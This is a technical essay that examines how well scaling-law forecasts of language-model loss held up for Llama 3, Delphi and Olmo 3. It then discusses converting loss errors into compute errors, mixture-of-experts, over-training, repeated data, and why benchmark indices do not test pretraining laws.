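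In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Dubey, Grattafiori and colleagues at Meta (2024) ran IsoFLOP experiments at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs. They extrapolated the best model size to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times their largest experimental budget. The forecast was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. This is a weak test of the forecast because Meta trained no model of a different size with the same budget. Loss changes so little near the best size that a moderately wrong size would have gone unnoticed, and Meta's choice may have been somewhat wrong. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that fitting parabolas to IsoFLOP results biases the estimated optimum even on artificial data without noise. They calculate that this bias made Llama 3 too small, which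 wasted 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

### Delphi

The best-documented forecast for a dense transformer comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. In May 2026, Will Held and the Marin community released Delphi, a suite of models built for forecasting. They had registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, and the actual loss came within 0.2% of it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, that model has 24.96 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOPs in total.

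The suite has 88 runs. *Meta Models* (2026), an independent analysis, fits the 81 runs between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and holds out the other seven: three at 10^21, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. The 10^23 run used 333 times as much compute as the largest fitted runs. One fitted model has 6.7 billion parameters and saw only 7 billion tokens. The 10^23 model is less than four times as large but was trained on 90 times as much text, so the forecast tested extrapolation in data at least as much as in size.

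Delphi follows one written recipe at every scale. It multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. This factor is 0.74 for the 6.7-billion-token run and 0.19 for the largest run, which used 628 billion tokens. Between those two runs, the batch size rises from about 131,000 tokens per update to 8.4 million. Testing the forecast also tests these rules. If the learning rate had been badly wrong for the largest run, the loss would have ended above the forecast, even if the Chinchilla equation described well-tuned models perfectly.

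The 0.2% error may make the method look more accurate than it is. *About Delphi* does not give the loss itself, but for a loss of around 2.3 nats (an assumed value), 0.2% is about 0.005 nats. That is less than the 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to the random seed, and the 10^23 run has only one seed. *Meta Models* reports an average error of 0.0182 nats for the team's forecasts of all seven held-out runs, measured on Paloma, a collection of texts from many domains. If both figures refer to the same kind of loss, the forecasts for the six smaller runs were off by about 0.020 nats on average, and the most distant forecast was the most accurate. Errors normally grow with distance, so some of the precision at 10^23 would then be luck. The average error of 0.0182 nats is still good, and it is probably a fairer measure of the method.

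A plain Chinchilla fit to the 81 smaller runs missed the seven larger ones by 0.149 nats on average, eight times the error of Marin's forecasts. *Meta Models* reduced this error to 0.0093 nats by training TabPFN, a general-purpose predictor, to correct the Chinchilla fit, but did so after the results were public. The corrected fit still missed the 10^23 run by 0.032 nats, compared with a typical error of 0.0044 nats when it predicted a left-out budget within the fitted range. Delphi's success therefore depended on a particular recipe and fitting method, and not every scaling law fitted to good data will predict as well.

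Mlodozeniec and Frei give another reason for caution. On four datasets, including Delphi, they found scaling laws that fit equally well but gave very different forecasts. The accuracy of Marin's forecast therefore depended not only on Delphi's runs but also on its researchers choosing a good law from those that fit the data.

The forecast also covers only loss. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard law fitted to the smaller Delphi models underpredicted the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 13 percentage points.

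### Olmo 3

A second check is possible because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo models with their data and training records. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to small models to compare a transformer with recurrent and hybrid designs. It then applied the transformer law to two finished transformers, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B.

They trained models of seven sizes, from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter. All five measurements for each size came from one long run. The learning rate stayed constant for most of the run, and at each of the five points they lowered it to zero over the last 5% of the tokens. This saves a great deal of compute, but the 35 losses come from only seven runs, so measurements from the same run share its random seed and any other peculiarities.

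The largest run used to fit the law took about 10^21 FLOPs. By the 6ND rule, training Olmo 3 7B on 5.93 trillion tokens took about 260 times as much compute, and training Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1,100 times as much. The law predicted a loss of 2.16 nats for the 7B model, and the measured loss was 2.17, an error of 0.28%. For the 32B model, it predicted 2.05, and the measured loss was 2.02, an error of 1.69%.

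These were not strictly forecasts, because both Olmo 3 models already existed. The learning-rate schedules of the large runs also differed from those of the small ones. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the laws are reliable enough to project performance at larger scales. The results support the weaker claim that the curve did not break down over a factor of 1,100, and that the larger model did better than the curve. But the errors for the two models have opposite signs. The measured loss fell by 0.15 nats between the 7B and the 32B model, while the law predicted a fall of only 0.11, so it missed about a quarter of the improvement. Assuming that the 32B model would be no better than the 7B would have given an error of only 7.4%, which makes the law's 1.69% error less impressive.

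Whether a large model does better or worse than its forecast can help to identify the cause of the error. Poorly tuned small models make the curve too steep, so the large model does worse than forecast. Leaving the embedding and output layers out of N, as Merrill and colleagues did, has the opposite effect because it makes the size penalty appear to fall too slowly among the smallest models. This may partly explain why the 32B model did better than forecast. The difference in schedules is another possible cause, and two test models are too few to separate the two effects.

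| Target | Fitted runs | Compute, relative to largest fitted run | Error in loss | Fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | up to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs | 190 | no loss forecast | yes, the model size |
| GPT-4 | not disclosed | at least 10,000 | no figure given | yes, soon after the start |
| Llama 3 405B | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs | 3,800 | no loss forecast | yes, the model size |
| Delphi 25B | 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs | 333 | 0.2% | yes, pre-registered |
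| Olmo 3 7B | 60 million to 1 billion parameters | 260 | 0.28% | no |
| Olmo 3 32B | 60 million to 1 billion parameters | 1,100 | 1.69% | no |

### From an error in loss to an error in compute

Stating a forecast's error as a percentage of total loss makes the forecast look more accurate than it is, because most of a large model's loss is irreducible and any law with a sensible estimate of the irreducible term, E, gets that part nearly right. Developers spend compute to lower the reducible part, which falls very slowly.

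Along the compute-optimal path, the loss is

L = E + K/C^γ

where K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α+β), as before. Differentiating with respect to C gives

dL/dC = −γK/C^(γ+1) = −γ(L − E)/C

For a small error ΔL, the relative error in compute is therefore

ΔC/C ≈ (ΔL/(L − E))/γ

leaving out the sign. The error grows twice. First it becomes a share of the reducible loss instead of the whole loss, and then it is divided by a small exponent. For larger errors the approximation fails, and the exact ratio between the compute needed for a loss L₂ and that needed for a loss L₁ is

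C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

Merrill and colleagues give E = 1.65, α = 0.252 and β = 0.213 for their transformers, which makes γ about 0.115. Olmo 3 7B has a reducible loss of 2.17 − 1.65 = 0.52 nats, and the forecast was off by 0.006 nats, or 1.2% of the reducible loss. Dividing 1.2% by γ gives the equivalent difference in compute. According to the law, a run with roughly 10% less compute would have reached the same loss.

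For Olmo 3 32B, the measured reducible loss is 0.37 nats, and the forecast was 0.034 nats too high, an error of 1.69% in the total loss. The linear approximation gives a compute error of 80%, which is too large for the approximation to be reliable. The exact formula gives (0.404/0.37)^8.66, or about 2.1, so by the fitted law a developer would have needed more than twice the compute to match Olmo 3 32B's loss.

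Strictly, the formula applies only to compute-optimal models, and Olmo 3 32B is not one, since the same law would put the best size for its budget at roughly 110 billion parameters. But in the full equation, increasing its parameters and tokens by equal factors until the predicted loss matches the measured one also takes 2.1 times the compute. The choice of constants changes this factor more. Merrill and colleagues also fitted a version with both exponents fixed at 0.22, which gives an E of 1.55 and a factor of 1.9 for the same gap of 0.034 nats. The upper ends of the 95% intervals from the first fit (E = 1.87, α = 0.34, β = 0.30) give a factor of 3.6. Combining all three upper ends is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since a higher E usually comes with higher exponents.

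Delphi's published model cards give neither E nor the exponents, so its conversion rests on assumed values. With a final loss of 2.3, an E of 1.8 and a γ of 0.18, the last two close to the refitted Chinchilla values, the errors convert as follows:

| Forecast | Error in loss | E | γ | Error in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.006 nats | 1.65 | 0.115 | about 10% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.034 nats | 1.65 | 0.115 | factor of 2.1 |
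| Delphi, largest run | 0.005 nats (assumed loss) | 1.8 (assumed) | 0.18 (assumed) | about 5% |
| Delphi, average of seven runs | 0.018 nats | 1.8 (assumed) | 0.18 (assumed) | about 20% |
| Delphi, plain Chinchilla fit | 0.149 nats | 1.8 (assumed) | 0.18 (assumed) | factor of 4 to 7 |

The last two rows apply the reducible loss assumed for the largest run to an average over smaller runs, so they show only the order of magnitude. The range in the last row covers both overestimates and underestimates. If E were 2.0 instead of 1.8, the error for the largest Delphi run would be about 9%. That forecast would still be accurate enough to plan a training run, and much better than the one for Olmo 3 32B.

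If a scaling law's percentage error in the loss stays constant as models grow, the equivalent error in compute increases. With the Olmo constants, an error of 1% in the loss corresponds to roughly 36% in compute for the 7B model and 47% for the 32B model, because the reducible loss shrinks while γ stays the same. An absolute forecast that is off by a factor of two in compute cannot show that one architecture needs half as much compute as another. Two architectures trained with the same recipe may share much of the error, so the comparison between them can be more accurate than either forecast.

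A scaling law's error bars can indicate how much of a forecast's accuracy was luck. Merrill and colleagues predict a loss of 2.15 for a compute-optimal transformer at 10^23 FLOPs, with a 95% interval from 2.00 to 2.23. At 10^21 FLOPs, the interval is narrower, from 2.45 to 2.55. Both Olmo 3 models used more than 10^23 FLOPs, and both forecasts missed by far less than the width of the 10^23 interval, so much larger misses would also have been consistent with the data. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest, because the bootstrap treated the 35 measurements as independent.

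### Reported misses and missing reports

Papers that report larger errors are mostly ones that propose a better method and need a weak baseline. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses Pythia, eight public transformers trained on the same amount of text. It fits laws to the five smallest, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicts how the rest, up to 12 billion, perform on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A power law without an irreducible loss was off by about 22%, and its prediction for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 nats too low. Adding the irreducible term cut the error to 5.9% for models trained on the standard text and 10.2% for those trained on a version without duplicates. These are large errors for a ninefold extrapolation. Part of the reason may be that results for one kind of word in one test are noisier than the average loss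 over ordinary text, but that doesn't explain why almost the same experiment gave errors of 6% and 10%.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* also warns that a straight line on logarithmic axes has no floor, so it predicts losses that are too low at very large compute. The report covers Delphi models after further training on mathematical text, with laws fitted up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and checked at 10^21 and 10^22. Leaving the largest budget out of the fit also makes the forecasts worse.

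The Chinchilla equation can miss even though it includes a floor, as the plain fit to Delphi did. Standard confidence intervals may not warn of such misses. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* simulated data resembling Pythia's and found that these intervals contain the true loss too rarely outside the fitted range of compute. The intervals assume that the equation is right, and errors in the equation matter most in extrapolation.

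Successful forecasts are probably overrepresented in published results. A company gains little from announcing that its largest model missed the forecast, and a researcher whose extrapolation fails may blame the training recipe and never publish the result. Engineers also use forecasts to detect faults during training. If the loss is higher than expected, they look for a fault, fix it and restart, which brings the finished run closer to the forecast. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) that the most prominent developers took a large risk on scaling laws before the laws were proven, and that they succeeded. That success is part of the reason those developers are prominent.

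Suppose ten teams each forecast one large run, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1%. Each team has a 16% chance of an error of 0.2% or less, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten does that well. If only the best result were published, readers would usually see an error of 0.2% or less, even though the method's typical error is several times larger.

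Public pre-registration removes much of this problem, because readers can see when a forecast was never followed up. This is the main reason to give Delphi more weight than the Olmo 3 checks, even though Delphi extrapolates less far than the 32B Olmo 3 check. Marin has since repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model that has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 before the launch, and that the finished run had a lower loss. This is a good outcome for the model, but it is still a forecasting error and should be counted with the others.

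## How far the tests fall short of frontier models

Delphi's forecast held over a factor of 333 in compute, and its largest run used 10^23 FLOPs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, puts the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. That is 5,000 times as much. The other openly documented tests come closer, but the small runs behind all of them are much further away:

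| Test | Test run, FLOPs | Grok 4 relative to test run | Grok 4 relative to largest fitted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi 25B | 10^23 | 5,000 (3.7 orders of magnitude) | 1.7 million (6.2) |
| Chinchilla 70B | 5.9 × 10^23 | 850 (2.9) | 170,000 (5.2) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | 470 (2.7) | 500,000 (5.7) |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 (1.1) | 50,000 (4.7) |

Llama 3 comes closest, but Meta forecast only its best size, not its loss. The gaps may already be twice as large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly an octillion (about 10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase takes a little over five years.

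Two careful fits give exponents that predict quite different losses over this distance. With 5,000 times more compute, 22% of the reducible loss remains if γ = 0.18, from the refitted Chinchilla constants, and 38% remains if γ = 0.115, from the Olmo fit. If the reducible loss at 10^23 FLOPs were 0.5 nats, it would fall to 0.11 nats in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

Estimates of total training compute can also include reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining scaling laws do not cover that stage. But even if half of Grok 4's compute had gone into it, the other half would still be 2,500 times Delphi's compute.

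Some leading models are much closer to the tested range. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that the largest Claude models may have used more. A budget of 10^26 FLOPs is less than three times that of Llama 3 405B. The bigger problem for models of this size is that developers may build and train them very differently from the small dense transformers in the fits.

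### What laboratories disclose

In November 2026, OpenAI released measurements of its pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI hesitated to release them because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, whose loss OpenAI measured on a fixed set of code from its codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

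This plot cannot test a scaling law, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training FLOPs. If compute grew at a steady rate and one power law held throughout, the loss would fall by less each year, because the reducible part would keep shrinking. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that at least one of these conditions did not hold. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and resumed scaling. A law relating loss to compute could still hold if that happened.

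The measurements may also be inconsistent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that they may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that fits more text into each token raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well, so an uncorrected curve could understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The held-out dataset is also small.

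Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that laboratories rarely share such data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how the company allocates compute. More detailed evidence mostly stays private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

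### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense transformer uses the same large blocks of weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of those blocks with smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameters N, which include all the experts, determine how much memory it needs. Its active parameters N_a, which include only the weights that one token uses, largely determine how much compute each token takes. The two counts are equal in a dense model, so the Chinchilla equation has only one parameter count, and it is unclear which to use for a mixture-of-experts model.

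Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models with budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. Each had 288 experts and used eight of them per token. Wan and colleagues found that even the number of active parameters, N_a, is a poor guide to compute. The usual estimate for training on D tokens is C ≈ 6N_aD, or six operations per active parameter per token. With attention over 8,192 tokens, the designs they sampled needed between 7 and 17, so the estimate can miss almost two thirds of the compute. They therefore count the operations per token directly.

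One simple way to extend the loss formula is to replace N with an effective size between the two counts:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D^β, where N_eff = N_a^(1−ρ) × N^ρ

With r = N/N_a, the ratio of total to active parameters, the size penalty becomes

A/(N_a^α × r^(ρα))

The factor r^(ρα) is the sparsity term. If ρ is 0, inactive parameters contribute nothing, and if ρ is 1, they contribute as much as active ones. Other formulas add variables for the number of experts or their size. Wan and colleagues object that each new variable adds constants to fit, and note that Hoffmann and colleagues used over 400 models to fit only five constants.

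Marin's mixture-of-experts model shows how much the choice matters. It has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and by the 6N_aD rule a budget of 10^23 FLOPs pays for about 1.04 trillion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla constants give these losses:

| Parameters used in the formula | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, 16 billion (ρ = 0) | 0.136 | 0.083 | 2.04 |
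| Effective, 45 billion (ρ = 1/2) | 0.094 | 0.083 | 1.99 |
| Total, 129 billion (ρ = 1) | 0.066 | 0.083 | 1.97 |

The first and last predictions differ by only 0.07 nats, but according to the same law, closing that gap would take almost nine times the compute. Also using the total count in the compute formula would overstate the training budget eightfold. The predicted losses are not comparable with Marin's own forecast of 2.252 because the text and tokenizer differ.

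The true answer probably lies between the two extremes. Wan and colleagues credit Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) with showing that models with many small experts consistently outperform dense ones, which suggests that inactive parameters help. But a token cannot use knowledge stored in an expert that the router did not pick, so counting all the inactive parameters in full gives too high a figure.

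The choice of parameter count changes only the coefficient A if every model in a series has the same ratio r, but it also changes the exponent if larger models are sparser. Suppose ρ is 1/2 and r rises from 8 to 32 while active parameters grow a thousandfold. The effective size then doubles relative to N_a. Fitting the law to active parameters alone would give an exponent of about 0.38 instead of 0.35, and forecasts from that fit would be wrong once developers stopped making their models sparser.

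Wan and colleagues also estimated how best to divide compute, C, between operations per token and number of tokens. In their fit, the best number of operations per token grows as C^0.544 and the best number of tokens as C^0.456. At 10^20 FLOPs, the fit gives about 3.3 billion operations per token and 31 billion tokens. The exponents are close to the equal split that Hoffmann and colleagues found for dense models, but extrapolating from 3 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^26 FLOPs with an exponent of 0.544 instead of 0.5 gives nearly twice as much compute per token.

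There is no single best sparsity. In the simple formula above, a larger r always lowers the loss, so the limit must come from another constraint, such as memory. Wan and colleagues compared three designs with almost the same compute per token, whose total parameters ranged from 5.3 to 10.0 billion. The design with the lowest loss is a reasonable choice for someone with plenty of memory, but not for everyone. Earlier studies in their review found diminishing returns beyond 256 experts, and also found that the benefits differ between memorisation and reasoning tasks, which suggests that the best sparsity depends on what the model is for.

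They also found that the range of nearly optimal designs widens as compute grows. If this continues, the exact shape of a frontier mixture-of-experts model matters less than that of a small one, and its loss should be easier to forecast. But their largest compute budget was less than a millionth of Grok 4's. For part of their search, they also assumed that designs keep their ranking when the network's width changes, and they tested this most thoroughly at 10^18 FLOPs, their smallest budget.

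### Training past the compute-optimal point

Over-training means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. Developers do it because smaller models take less compute to run, including during reinforcement learning, when a model has to generate a lot of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say in passing that frontier models have up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Laboratories do not publish the numbers that would confirm this.

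The Chinchilla equation predicts what this costs. Let k be the token-to-parameter ratio D/N, and suppose that α = β. Since C = 6ND, the number of parameters is √(C/6k) and the number of tokens is √(kC/6). Substituting both into the equation gives

reducible loss = (A × k^(α/2) + B/k^(α/2)) × (6/C)^(α/2)

The exponent of C does not depend on k, so over-training at a constant ratio raises the whole curve without changing its slope on logarithmic axes.

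In the invented example with both exponents at 1/3, the best ratio is 27 tokens per parameter. At 2,700 tokens per parameter, the same compute budget trains a model one tenth the size, and the reducible loss is 31% higher. Matching the compute-optimal model's loss at this ratio takes five times the compute. The resulting model has 22% as many parameters as the compute-optimal one and is trained on 22 times as many tokens. The extra training compute can be worthwhile for a model with millions of users, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

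The formula's predictions are less certain at such ratios. In this example, the size penalty makes up 82% of the reducible loss at 2,700 tokens per parameter, compared with half at the optimum, so an error in A or α changes the predicted loss more. If α and β differ, the two penalties also fall at different rates, and the slope changes gradually as compute grows.

In 2024, Gadre and colleagues assembled a grid of over-trained transformers with up to about 640 tokens per parameter. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) refitted the Chinchilla equation to this grid, leaving out the 10% of runs that used the most compute. The typical error in predicting the excluded runs was about 3.7%, compared with 2.3% in the same test on the original Chinchilla runs. Over-training may not explain the difference, because the two sets of runs differ in more than their token ratios. But 3.7% is a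 large error for a short extrapolation, given that the predicted loss for Olmo 3 32B was off by 1.69% over a factor of 1,100.

The result for Olmo 3 7B is more encouraging. The predicted loss was off by only 0.28%, even though the model was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter and the runs used to fit its scaling law went up to only 160. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, close to the fitted range, yet its error was six times as large. So over-training does not seem to have caused the larger error in this case. Both models are well below the roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter that Patel and Han's figure implies if the optimum is about 20. Beck and colleagues have also over-trained xLSTM models.

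### Repeated data

Over-training uses up text quickly. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with Grok 4's budget would have about 2 trillion parameters and train on 41 trillion tokens. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, it would have 200 billion parameters and need about 400 trillion tokens. A developer who runs out of suitable text has to repeat some of it. Strict filtering makes the shortage worse. Patel and Han argue that large models may do better with more text of lower average quality than with dozens of passes over a small, clean collection.

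The Chinchilla equation cannot describe the effect of repeating data because it has only one variable, D, for data. If D counts every token processed, the equation predicts that a tenth pass over a book improves the model as much as a new book would. Counting only distinct tokens would instead mean that even a second pass brings no improvement.

The equation cannot represent overfitting either, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. With D held fixed, the penalty A/N^α falls as N grows and B/D^β stays the same, so a larger model has a lower predicted loss for any positive constants. The equation also fails when there is very little data. With the refitted constants, a model trained on 1,000 tokens would have a data penalty of about 166 nats, although guessing uniformly among 32,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only 10.4 nats.

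An earlier correction by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) discounts repeated tokens. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of extra passes, the formula uses an effective amount of data

D' = U + U × d × (1 − e^(−R/d))

where d is a fitted constant. With d = 15, for illustration, four passes count as 3.7 passes of fresh text, 40 passes count as 15, and no amount of repetition counts as more than 16. The benefit of repetition therefore levels off. But the discount has no term that makes the loss rise when a model is too large for its data.

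In May 2026, Bryant and Liu proposed a replacement that does:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^p/D^q

Here T is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats, D is the number of distinct tokens, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first two terms of h are the familiar penalties for a small network and short training. The new third term grows with the size of the network and shrinks with the number of distinct tokens, and further training does not reduce it. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀. When h is small, the fraction is nearly equal to h, and if the third term is also negligible, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla equation.

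To find the largest useful model for a given collection of text, suppose that training is unlimited, so that b/T^β vanishes. Setting the derivative of the other two terms with respect to N to zero gives

αa/N^α = pc × N^p/D^q, and so N = (αa × D^q/(pc))^(1/(α+p))

Beyond this size, adding parameters raises the best achievable loss. This limit rises with the amount of distinct text. In one of Bryant and Liu's experiments, small networks that classified images of handwritten digits reached the limit at around 250,000 parameters for 60,000 images.

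Bryant and Liu tested the formula on four sets of their own experiments and five published sets of language-model runs. In each test, they held out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most distinct data. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests, where the best competitor's error was typically 1.5 times as large. On the published runs, it did best even where the models had seen each token only once.

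Only one of the researchers' own four experiments used language models, and it produced one of the new formula's two failures. The models trained repeatedly on short children's stories, and another formula better predicted the runs that used the most compute. The Chinchilla equation was off by about 18% on those runs and the correction by Muennighoff and colleagues by about 8%. Only one of the five published collections contains repeated data. The evidence that the new formula handles repetition in language models therefore comes from few experiments, all tiny by frontier standards.

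Bryant and Liu also assume some of the formula's behaviour. They require the loss to return to L₀ when an infinitely large network trains on a finite amount of data, even in a single pass, but nobody can observe that limit. The formula also describes the lowest loss at any point in training, so it applies when a developer stops training before the model gets worse. It has eight constants to fit, compared with five in the Chinchilla equation.

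### Whether the power law could bend

Bryant and Liu change the formula for cases in which data is scarce. A more general worry is that the exponent itself might change at some scale, even with plenty of fresh text. On logarithmic axes, a power law for reducible loss is a straight line. A broken neural scaling law joins several straight segments with smooth bends. With one bend, and compute as the only input, it can take the form

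reducible loss = b/C^γ₁ × (1 + (C/C*)^(1/f))^(f(γ₁−γ₂))

The loss falls with exponent γ₁ well below the break C*, where the second factor is close to 1, and with exponent γ₂ well above it. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to many inputs at once, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. The extended formula can also describe losses that fall and then rise, as happens when a model overfits or the learning rate becomes too high. The paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than with earlier formulas, over a varied set of tasks and architectures. In one example, the formula extrapolates by a factor of ten in several inputs at once. That is impressive for such a complicated function, but small compared with the factor of 5,000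 between Delphi and Grok 4.

A break beyond the range of the data barely changes the loss within it. If the exponent of the invented law drops from γ = 1/6 to 1/12 at 10^24 FLOPs, with f = 1, the reducible loss at 10^23 FLOPs is about 0.274 nats. The break accounts for only 0.002 nats of that, a tenth of the variation that Kaplan and colleagues attribute to the random seed, so a forecast that ignored the break would easily pass a test on the scale of Delphi's. But at 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, the reducible loss is 0.111 nats instead of the forecast 0.066, and reaching the forecast loss would take 500 times more compute.

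A flexible formula does not solve this problem. It can describe a bend already present in the data, but the constants for a later bend would be guesses, and each added constant lets the fitted curve vary more at scales where there are no runs to constrain it.

People who expect the law to continue can cite a long record, from Kaplan and colleagues' small models to OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, quotes them as saying that test loss scales predictably and that each major GPT number has meant roughly a hundredfold increase. According to figures Parekh cites, training compute grew about 50-million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra. Raschka takes OpenAI's published losses as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued.

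This record makes an abrupt end to improvement less likely, but it is not a test of one law over nearly eight orders of magnitude. Developers changed their data, architectures and training methods along the way, and researchers fitted new constants. A series of short curves with different slopes would also look like steady progress. The evidence for a single fixed law comes from forecasts like those for Delphi, Olmo 3 and GPT-4, each of which covers only part of that range.

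So far, the public forecasts show no sign that loss falls more slowly at large scale than scaling laws predict. Such a slowdown would push losses above the predictions, by a margin that grows with compute, but Olmo 3 32B and Marin's mixture-of-experts model both had lower losses than their laws predicted. The most useful check would be a series of increasingly large runs from one recipe, all left out of the data used to fit the law, because researchers cannot tell the start of a slowdown from an unlucky random seed with a single run.

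### Why benchmark indices do not test a pretraining law

The scores of frontier models have kept rising, but this does not prove that the scaling laws still hold. The usual evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A pretraining law predicts a model's loss before any later training, while a benchmark score reflects everything the developer did, including that later training.

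Reinforcement learning can raise scores a great deal while the pretraining loss stays the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives similar figures for three Claude models:

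| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

A model with a lower pretraining loss can even score lower on the same index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, 12 points less. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, and the index scores come from different evaluation settings, so small differences mean little. These inconsistencies are less likely to explain a 22-point gap between models from the same company with equal loss.

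Total training compute can't show whether scaling laws hold for frontier models either. According to an Epoch AI analysis, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and still produced a stronger model by scaling up the later stages of training. A plot of scores against compute could therefore make the scaling law appear to fail, even though the comparison doesn't measure pretraining loss.

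The timing of capability gains supports the same conclusion. nostalgebraist (2024) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling slowly then. It began to fall much faster in early 2026, but according to Radar Digital, measured capability did not accelerate to the same extent.

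Better data and algorithms also raise benchmark scores, even when the compute budget stays the same. Patel and Han trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOPs, combining public training recipes and public text collections from different years. At that budget, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and improvements in the models had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times as much compute. The exact numbers may not apply to frontier models, since Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most.

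When developers disclose too little about a language model to estimate its training compute directly, Epoch AI reasonably fills the gap by inferring the compute from the model's benchmark scores. But in a plot of scores against compute, such a model would lie close to the trend because its compute was estimated from that trend.

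## How to compare RWKV with a transformer

The large-scale forecasts described so far were all for transformers. Testing whether a scaling law carries over to RWKV takes two kinds of experiment. One is to train RWKV alone at many scales and check whether its loss follows a curve of the same form, as RWKV's developers did in 2023. The other is to train a transformer by the same recipe and measure how far apart the two curves are and whether they fall at the same rate, as a small 2026 study did.

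### How RWKV works

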